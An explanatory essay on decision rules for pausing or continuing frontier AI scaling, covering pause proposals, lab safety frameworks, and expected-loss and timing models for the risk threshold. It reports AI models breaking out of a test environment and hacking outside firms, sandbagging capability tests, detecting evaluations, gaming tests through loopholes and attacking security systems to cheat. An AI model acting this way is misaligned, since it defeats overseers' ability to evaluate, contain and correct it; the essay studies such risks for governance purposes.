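# Decision rules for pausing or continuing AI scaling when control is uncertain

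## Frontier scaling, loss of control and the idea of a conditional pause

A decision rule for AI scaling sets out in advance which evidence about a new AI model would lead a developer or government to continue and which would lead it to pause. A pause halts a specified activity, such as training or internal use, until a stated condition is met. The rules discussed here apply to frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Scaling means raising that capability with more computing power, better methods or research that AI systems help carry out. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this continually without knowing whether the next model will stay under their control.

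### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which engineers call weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, from which it learns general patterns. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward the outputs they want, alternating between training and testing. They then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and to software that lets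 it work through a long task with little supervision.

A company's staff can use a new model internally before the public has access to it, and outsiders usually know little about what it does there. The most important internal use is AI research, where the model writes code and runs experiments that contribute to its successors. If the company later releases the model, it either gives customers access to a hosted version or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

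Each of these steps is a separate decision because each changes what could go wrong and what anyone could still undo. Starting a pretraining run takes a great deal of money and produces capabilities that nobody can fully predict, but at that point the model has no users and few ways to act. Testing gives it more ways to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into outside companies. Internal use can give the model access to the company's own code and computers, and a model used in AI research could pass its flaws on to later models. After release, a company can withdraw a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

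Halting one step of AI development also leaves the others open. A company that holds back a release may still use the same model to build a stronger one. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that treats the steps separately. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release. Developers would also have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

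### What losing control would mean

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That is a much stronger condition than misbehaviour, since models often misbehave and their developers correct them.

A model is misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users, which can happen without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A model is controllable if its developers can direct, correct and stop it even when it pursues aims they did not intend. The agent in the experiment was misaligned but entirely controllable. The worry about frontier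 models is that some future system will be misaligned and also so good at planning, deception and evading oversight that its developers cannot correct it.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The setting includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach and what it has permission to do. Controllability therefore depends partly on the model and partly on where people deploy it. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has far fewer opportunities to undermine control than the same model running experiments on a company's computing cluster.

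Nobody can yet measure the chance of a loss of control, because it has never happened on the scale at issue and there is no record from which to compute a frequency. Experts also disagree about the risk. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others think the whole scenario implausible. They differ about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers lack detailed models of how a loss of control would unfold and cannot say at what level of capability it would become likely.

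Tests of the models themselves are hard to interpret because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task. A reassuring result could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it gamed the test, and the second explanation becomes more plausible as models improve.

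The capabilities being assessed also keep changing. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but they worked from evidence published before December 2025. By September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, not a measurement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research priority, and for now any figure for the probability that a given model is uncontrollable is a matter of judgement.

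### From a six-month halt to pacing

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March with 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), other AI research and the use of products already on the market would continue.

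The proposed pause was unconditional, as it would have begun at once regardless of any model's test results. No coordinated halt followed, and when the six months ended the institute was publicising calls for regulation.

Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so experiments on them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. This argument is fair for laboratory research but weaker against the letter's other aim, to give regulators and auditors time to organise, because they could have started with the models they had.

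In the same year, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, set out a different design, the responsible scaling policy, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. This is a conditional pause, in which development continues by default and halts only when a specified observation, the trigger, occurs. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay defending the approach, presents it as the concrete alternative to pause campaigns that the essay's author found nebulous. METR was more guarded and expected companies' voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

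Anthropic built such a commitment into its own policy but dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Semafor reported, partly because an executive saw no sense in binding one company while competitors pressed ahead. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes a new trigger. It suggests that laboratories should watch for early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and pause if they see them before protective measures are in place.

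Some proposals mix the two designs. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute lists with 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would start without any trigger, but it would end only after there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for its pause but did not say what evidence would end it.

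*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They were concerned that automating AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, because no such tools existed and each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, cautioned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

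Company leaders went further on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the OpenAI incident had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. They had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who highlighted the objection that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government.

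Amodei proposed pacing, which limits how fast capability rises without halting development. He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible.

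Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, more than the United States' lead over China allows, so a domestic slowdown would end before the work was finished.

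Pacing and pausing overlap in practice. A pacing scheme that requires a waiting period before a new model is allowed to assist AI research pauses one use of that model. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That amounts to a conditional pause, though he did not say in that passage what evidence would trigger it.

### The decision problem

A developer might have finished training a model and need to decide whether to let it work on AI research. For simplicity, we assume that the model is either controllable or uncontrollable in this setting. The developer doesn't know which, and more tests may change its opinion but are unlikely to settle the matter before it must decide. Going ahead with an uncontrollable model is a false continue, and holding back a controllable one is a false pause.

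A false pause does real harm, which grows every month as useful advances are delayed. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. Still, a developer that discovers its mistake can resume, which stops the losses from growing. A false continue might do very little harm if the model has few permissions and staff notice the trouble early. At worst, it leads to a loss of control that no later decision can reverse.

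Pausing can also have irreversible effects. If a less careful rival takes the lead during a pause, the developer may not regain it after resuming, and the rival may then commit the false continue itself. Sacks's objection depends on this possibility. How much weight the objection deserves depends on how far ahead the developer is and whether the rival would also slow down.

Governments face the same choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Companies keep training models while officials deliberate, so putting off the decision allows scaling to continue in the meantime.

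The two errors also differ in how easily anyone can learn from them. Everyone would notice a catastrophe, but a false pause may never be discovered, because a model that is never used provides no evidence that it would have been safe. The error of continuing with an uncontrollable model can also go unnoticed if nothing bad happens for a while. From the outside this looks exactly like success, and a developer could take several such episodes as evidence that its judgement was sound.

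A pause by itself leaves a developer with the same model and the same doubts about it. Amodei objects to describing AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Similarly, a six-month pause could change the decision at the end of it if researchers use the time to test the model, repair it or build better safeguards.

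Whoever decides whether to pause scaling has to do more than compare the harm from pausing unnecessarily with the harm from continuing with an uncontrollable model. They also have to say how probable it must be that the model is uncontrollable before pausing becomes the better choice. A developer that treated any chance of catastrophe as decisive could never train another frontier model, because nobody can reduce that chance to zero. If it waited for proof of danger, the proof might come too late to act on.

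## What a pause rule must specify

A complete pause rule must specify seven things. The first two are a quantity to observe, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and a trigger, the value at which a pause begins. The rule must also state which activity stops and what evidence would let it start again (the release condition). It must name a decider, who judges whether the trigger or the release condition has occurred. Finally, it must set a date for the next review and a default, the action that applies when the evidence is missing or unclear.

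OpenAI applies a small rule of this kind to its own training runs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models using tools during training for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they do not have to prove that anything is wrong before pausing. The rule is incomplete because the announcement gives no condition for restarting the activity.

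A rule for a whole model needs the same parts, but the evidence takes weeks to gather and may still not settle the matter.

### From evidence to action

Let *E* be the set of all the evidence that the decider might have by the review date. A decision rule is a function *d*, fixed in advance, that assigns one of three actions to every member of *E*:

*d* : *E* → {continue, test further, pause}

To define the function, the writer marks out two regions of *E*. Region *T* contains the results that trigger a pause, and region *R* contains the results that justify going ahead. For a particular body of evidence *e*:

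- *d*(*e*) = pause, if *e* is in *T*
- *d*(*e*) = continue, if *e* is in *R*
- *d*(*e*) = test further, if *e* is in neither

The two regions rarely cover every possible result. A middling score may fall in neither, and so may a good score from a model that could have recognised the test. Further testing is sensible in such cases, and the review date prevents it from continuing indefinitely. If the evidence still lies outside both regions on that date, the default determines whether the developer continues or pauses. The default should also determine whether the activity runs or stops during testing.

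A pause should not end just because whatever started it has disappeared. Suppose a developer stops training because a model broke out of its test environment, and a week then passes without a second breakout. The evidence from that week is no longer in *T*, but nobody has learned why the model broke out. Training would resume anyway under a rule that ends the pause as soon as the evidence leaves *T*. Requiring the evidence to enter *R* first would keep training paused until there is an explanation or a repair.

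### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for an immediate halt. Later that year, advocates of a conditional pause proposed regulations that would require developers to stop improving a model's capabilities once it crossed a threshold on standardised tests. Their example was autonomous replication, a model's ability to make working copies of itself without human help. A developer would stop when its model could complete, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, and could resume after providing sufficient evidence that the associated risks would not arise.

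The threshold was below full ability to leave some room for error. These advocates preferred to wait for it because a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. They also expected more people to support a halt if there was visible evidence of danger.

METR gave its responsible scaling policies five components, which correspond to most of the seven parts. Limits are the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, and evaluation is the procedure for catching early signs of them. Protections are the measures that contain the risk, and the response is to pause until those measures are good enough. Accountability covers outside scrutiny and how a developer changes its policy. METR left each developer to set the values. It accepted that protections for some capabilities, such as automating AI research, might depend on advances in basic science, and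 that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas, described their simplest form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if the protections are not ready. His example is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

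It is hard to know when a model has reached this point. A conclusive test would require novices to build and release real weapons, so evaluators set easier tasks, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from being a useful adviser, but passing them does not show that it is close. Karnofsky proposes a buffer that makes the protections compulsory when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

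### Current frameworks and the superintelligence statement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if, for example, it brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. When a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

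OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. It also uses "holistic judgment" to make the final determination, so two models with the same scores could be treated differently. OpenAI has good reason to use judgment, because any single test can mislead and a rigid cut-off would force the company to ignore other things it knew. However, outsiders then cannot work out from the evidence what OpenAI ought to have done.

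OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it lacked the evidence to rule that out. This statement describes past decisions and doesn't bind the company to do the same next time.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels and an earlier alert threshold that warns when a model may be approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It must also produce one before high-risk internal use if the model can greatly accelerate AI research. Further development requires only adequate security for the weights, so a model can pass a critical level and stay in training.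 An "appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, criticises the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

The comparison also includes the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is scientific consensus and public support for developing it.

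The table rewrites all seven proposals in the same form.

| Proposal | Quantity and trigger | Activity halted | Release condition | Decider | Next review | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | None; starts at once | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months; no evidence specified | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | Blank after six months | Paused for six months, then blank |
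| Conditional pause, 2023 | Threshold on standard tests of dangerous abilities | Capability improvement | Sufficient evidence that the risk will not arise | Regulator, not named | Blank | Some room for error in the threshold |
| METR, 2023 | Dangerous capabilities that each developer lists | Further scaling, deployment or both | Sufficiently improved protections | Developer, with outside scrutiny | Blank | Pause if scaling "strongly might be" unsafe |
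| Carnegie Endowment, 2024 | A named capability, or signs that it is near | Deployment and, if needed, development | Named protections in place | Developer or regulator | Blank | A buffer, otherwise blank |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability in any of three areas | Further development | Critical-standard safeguards specified | OpenAI's leadership | No date | In practice, "cannot rule out" has counted as reached |
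| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None; starts at once | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Blank | Blank | Prohibited |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical level, with an earlier alert | Release and some internal use | Remaining risk judged acceptable | Unnamed internal body | Whole framework, at least yearly | Mostly blank |

Every proposal identifies an activity to halt, and most describe a trigger. The proposals are weakest on review dates. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, but nobody has to reconsider a particular pause by a set date. Most of the writers also left the default vague, although it was their biggest disagreement in 2023.

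### Who has to prove what

Supporters of responsible scaling policies called them pauses done right. They argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign to have that condition written into the policies. They also argued that companies would find it easier to give up possible profits from future models than to stop work already under way. People who doubted dangerous capabilities would ever arrive could agree to such a policy too, since it would never restrict anything if those doubts were right.

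Supporters of this case thought that careful evaluators, if free to give a model extra training on a task, could reliably find out whether it was able to do something dangerous if it tried. While models were weak, such tests would be nearly all that anyone needed. Finding out whether a capable model would try is much harder. For models that might be able to take over, supporters wanted every policy to admit that nobody yet knew what evidence would show they were safe. A developer that reached this level would have to stop until researchers understood the inner workings of its models well enough to rule out deception.

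Supporters of the 2023 letter replied that scaling should stop immediately and not resume until developers had shown that it was safe. They were alarmed by a race to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, rather than by any particular capability. They also distrusted promises to pause "until" protections are ready, because it may turn out that nobody can make the next generation of models safe. A company that judges its own pause is under the same competitive pressure that made it scale, which discourages it from pausing and encourages it to resume early. They therefore wanted developers to prove to an outside body that scaling was safe before going ahead.

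Risk estimates do not fully explain who supported an immediate pause and who supported responsible scaling policies. Some advocates of these policies would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause if the decision had been theirs. They feared that campaigning for one would produce a partial pause, which might stop only some countries or restrict large training runs while other ways of improving models went ahead. They thought more people would agree on conditions for pausing than on an immediate pause, and they did not regard the first list of conditions as complete.

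The two defaults give opposite answers to the same ambiguous evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model it was testing. Critical capability would mean, for example, that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The early results were strong but did not establish that it could. On this evidence, all of Astra's training could continue if development may run until someone demonstrates a Critical capability, but all of it had to stop if the developer must demonstrate safety first.

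OpenAI chose a course between the two, pausing the activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and allowing the others to continue. After the July break-out, it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models intended for release. By 18 August it was holding back its largest planned run. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A developer that had waited for this confirmation would have acted more than three weeks later.

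The default matters only when the evidence lies outside both *T* and *R*. This seldom happens with a weak model, because the developer can show that it lacks the dangerous ability, so the burden of proof is easy to meet. As models become capable enough to do harm and to recognise tests, the evidence falls outside both more often, until the default decides almost every case. Both sides of the 2023 dispute placed the burden on the developer at that stage, but they disagreed about whether companies would notice in time that they had reached it and about who should judge the proof.

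### Triggers that move

A trigger has little force if the developer can redefine it once a model meets it. If AI companies had written if-then commitments in 2020, they might have promised to pause when a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments. Advocates of retroactive if-then commitments conclude that companies should act as though they had made that promise, stopping now and resuming only when safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and developers have put them in place. On this view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if it did not meet the imagined condition exactly.

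The argument depends on hindsight, because its advocates choose the imaginary promises after seeing how models turned out. A writer in 2020 might also have picked milestones that proved harmless. Deception that researchers provoke and detect in an experiment may be less dangerous than the word "deception" suggested six years ago, when nobody could say what form it would take. Developers sometimes learn things that justify changing a trigger, but the exercise is still a useful check on them. A developer that wants to relax a trigger should be able to show that it would have accepted the new wording before any model came close to meeting the old one.

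OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the statement about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the timing to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The measures OpenAI announced that day were stricter, with stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a demand for better evidence of aligned behaviour. The timing is still a weakness, because people who rewrite a threshold while a particular model is waiting know what they would lose under each possible wording.

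The old wording also gave OpenAI wide latitude. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pause model development at the Critical threshold while the company worked out further safeguards. Read literally, it required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same statement in which it first said that Astra might be Critical, so on a generous reading the required halt could have begun and ended on the same day.

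Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Some freedom is reasonable, because an early warning will sometimes be a false alarm. An earlier version of the framework, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, gave the company more freedom. If a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could therefore design a new test instead of pausing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

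METR wanted developers to avoid changing their policies in a rushed or opaque way. A stronger protection would let a stricter trigger take effect at once but apply a looser one only to later models, so that the model that prompted the change stayed under the old rule.

### Release conditions and self-certification

OpenAI itself decided when to end its August pause. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later it announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

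OpenAI did publish evidence. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided cheating.

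These are large improvements on the previous model, but they do not show that the result is sufficient. OpenAI's framework requires staff to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard but does not state what any of those thresholds should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that the sections on safeguards do not specify the level of assurance they must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

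According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards listed in its own 186-page report were followed.

Such lists have some value, since isolating and monitoring a model makes it less likely to break out, and a developer knows its own systems best. But completing an item shows only that the developer did the work. A company can tick off installing a better monitor even if the monitor wouldn't catch a model trying to evade it. Karnofsky describes a more demanding condition, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get dangerous behaviour out of the model and approves the safeguards only if the team fails.

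The superintelligence statement has the opposite fault. No company could meet its release condition alone, but nobody is responsible for deciding how much agreement counts as a consensus or how strong public support must be. A ban on these terms could continue long after the danger has passed because no one has the authority to end it. It could also end too soon if a government simply declared that the experts agreed. To avoid both faults, a rule must give the decision to a body outside the company and specify in advance which results would be enough.

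## The risk threshold for pausing

A developer can choose between continuing and pausing by comparing what it expects to lose in each case. Let *p* be the probability that the next model is uncontrollable, *L* the loss from a false continue and *D* the loss from a false pause. Both losses must be in the same unit, such as lives or dollars. A correct decision counts as no loss.

| | Model is controllable | Model is uncontrollable |
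|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | *L* |
| Pause | *D* | 0 |

A developer that continues loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pL*. If it pauses, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*. It should therefore continue only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*

Adding *pD* to both sides and dividing by *D* + *L* gives

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which continuing and pausing have the same expected loss.

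Suppose the loss from a false pause, *D*, is 1 unit and the loss from a false continue, *L*, is 99. The break-even probability is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A developer that puts *p* at 5% expects to lose 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 by continuing and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 by pausing, so it should pause, even though it thinks the model is very probably controllable. Continuing at 5% would make sense only if *L* were below 19*D*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *D*. With *D* still at 1, it would be 0.1% if *L* were 999 and 10% if *L* were 9.

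An uncontrollable model will not always cause a catastrophe, so *L* is the average harm across the possible outcomes. If one uncontrollable model in ten caused a catastrophe with 990 units of harm and the rest did no harm, *L* would be 99. *L* includes only the harm that pausing would prevent. If the developer restarted the same model unchanged after the pause, or a rival released a similar one, much of the harm would happen anyway and *L* would be smaller.

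### What the two losses contain

The largest item in *D* may be the deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Suppose, generously, that the next model would end all these deaths as soon as a developer used it, and that an uncontrollable one would kill all 8 billion people alive. A false pause of one year would then result in 62 million deaths and a false continue in 8 billion, which puts the break-even probability just under 0.8%. For a pause of one month, it would be about 0.06%. A realistic *D* would be smaller, because no single model is likely to end all deaths and new treatments need clinical trials before they reach patients.

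The risk threshold for a pause can be low even after counting lost income. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. The same figures give a rough threshold for a pause. If a pause cost Americans 1% of one year's output, or $850 each, and an uncontrollable model would kill them all, the break-even probability of such a model would be below 0.01%.

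A pause on one activity may also free resources for others. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that a temporary limit on automating AI research need not slow innovation overall. Engineers and chips could move to applied tools in other sciences, to defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or to making AI research itself safer. That would lower *D*, but only if the engineers and chips were put to use elsewhere. However, *D* could be very large if the pause gave a careless rival the lead.

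The value of *L* is even less certain, since the harm could range from the damage of an ordinary cyberattack to the death of everyone alive and the loss of all future generations. Many people also feel that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although the risk to each individual is the same. Anyone who agrees should set *L* higher than expected deaths alone would suggest.

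### Bostrom: launching now, later or never

Bostrom arrives at a threshold of 97%. He considers only the interests of people alive today and measures them in years of life. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

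(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The break-even formula gives the same answer. A person who forgoes a successful launch loses 1,360 years (*D*), and one who dies in a failed launch loses 40 (*L*). The threshold is therefore 1,360/(1,360 + 40), or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, *D* would be 20 and the threshold would be 33%.

The threshold is so high because the only alternative to launching is never launching, so a mistaken pause forfeits the entire gain. Few people propose a permanent pause, and Bostrom's second model lets the developer choose when to launch. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year, while safety work gradually reduces the risk of launching. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived a launch.

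*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows in its tables that the best delay depends strongly on how fast safety work reduces risk. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. With a 5% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year would remove only half a percentage point of risk, so the best choice is to launch immediately. If safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is best even at 95% risk, but at 99% it is best never to launch.

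These results also depend on how people value the distant future. Suppose they value each year of life 3% less than the year before. The centuries after a successful launch then count for much less, while the risk of dying soon counts almost as much as before. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, this discount changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

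Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. This assumes that developers can safely contain such a system while they test it. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing in July 2026, so the pause is itself risky. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could push development into military programmes or to less careful countries, or could become permanent, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

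### Jones: growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated the highest one-off risk of extinction that a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. If *U*₀ is total welfare without AI and *U*₁ is total welfare with AI that works, the cut-off is

1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

This is the break-even formula again, with *D* = *U*₁ − *U*₀ and *L* = *U*₀. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the cut-offs when AI raises growth to 10% and when it makes consumption infinite overnight. The number γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

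| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they are. When γ is 2 or above, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable. Jones considers the higher values more plausible, because at γ = 1 society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. The ceiling does not limit the welfare gained from longer lives, so the cut-offs rise sharply when AI also halves mortality.

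Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the cut-off. Jones lowered the discount rate until the distant future counted for nearly as much as the present. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left mortality unchanged, because extinction would then destroy a more valuable future. If AI halved mortality, the cut-off rose from 30% to 91%, because people in every future generation would live longer and, since Jones held the birth rate constant, the population would also be larger.

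Like Bostrom's 97%, these figures compare using AI with never using it. A society that would accept a 91% risk if the choice were now or never should still wait if another year would bring the risk down to 80%. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while investment in safety is reducing the risk, but leaves this out of the calculation.

### Carlsmith: the price of one more year

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, accepts Bostrom's setup of the timing problem but concludes that a longer delay is justified. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The disagreement begins with the annual death rate, which is 0.75% (about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people), not 2.5%.

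The lower figure is right for a short pause because it is the share of people who die in a year. Bostrom's figure is higher because he spreads everyone's deaths evenly over time, which brings many of them forward. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% in Bostrom's model lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but even a rate of 1.5% would give about five years.

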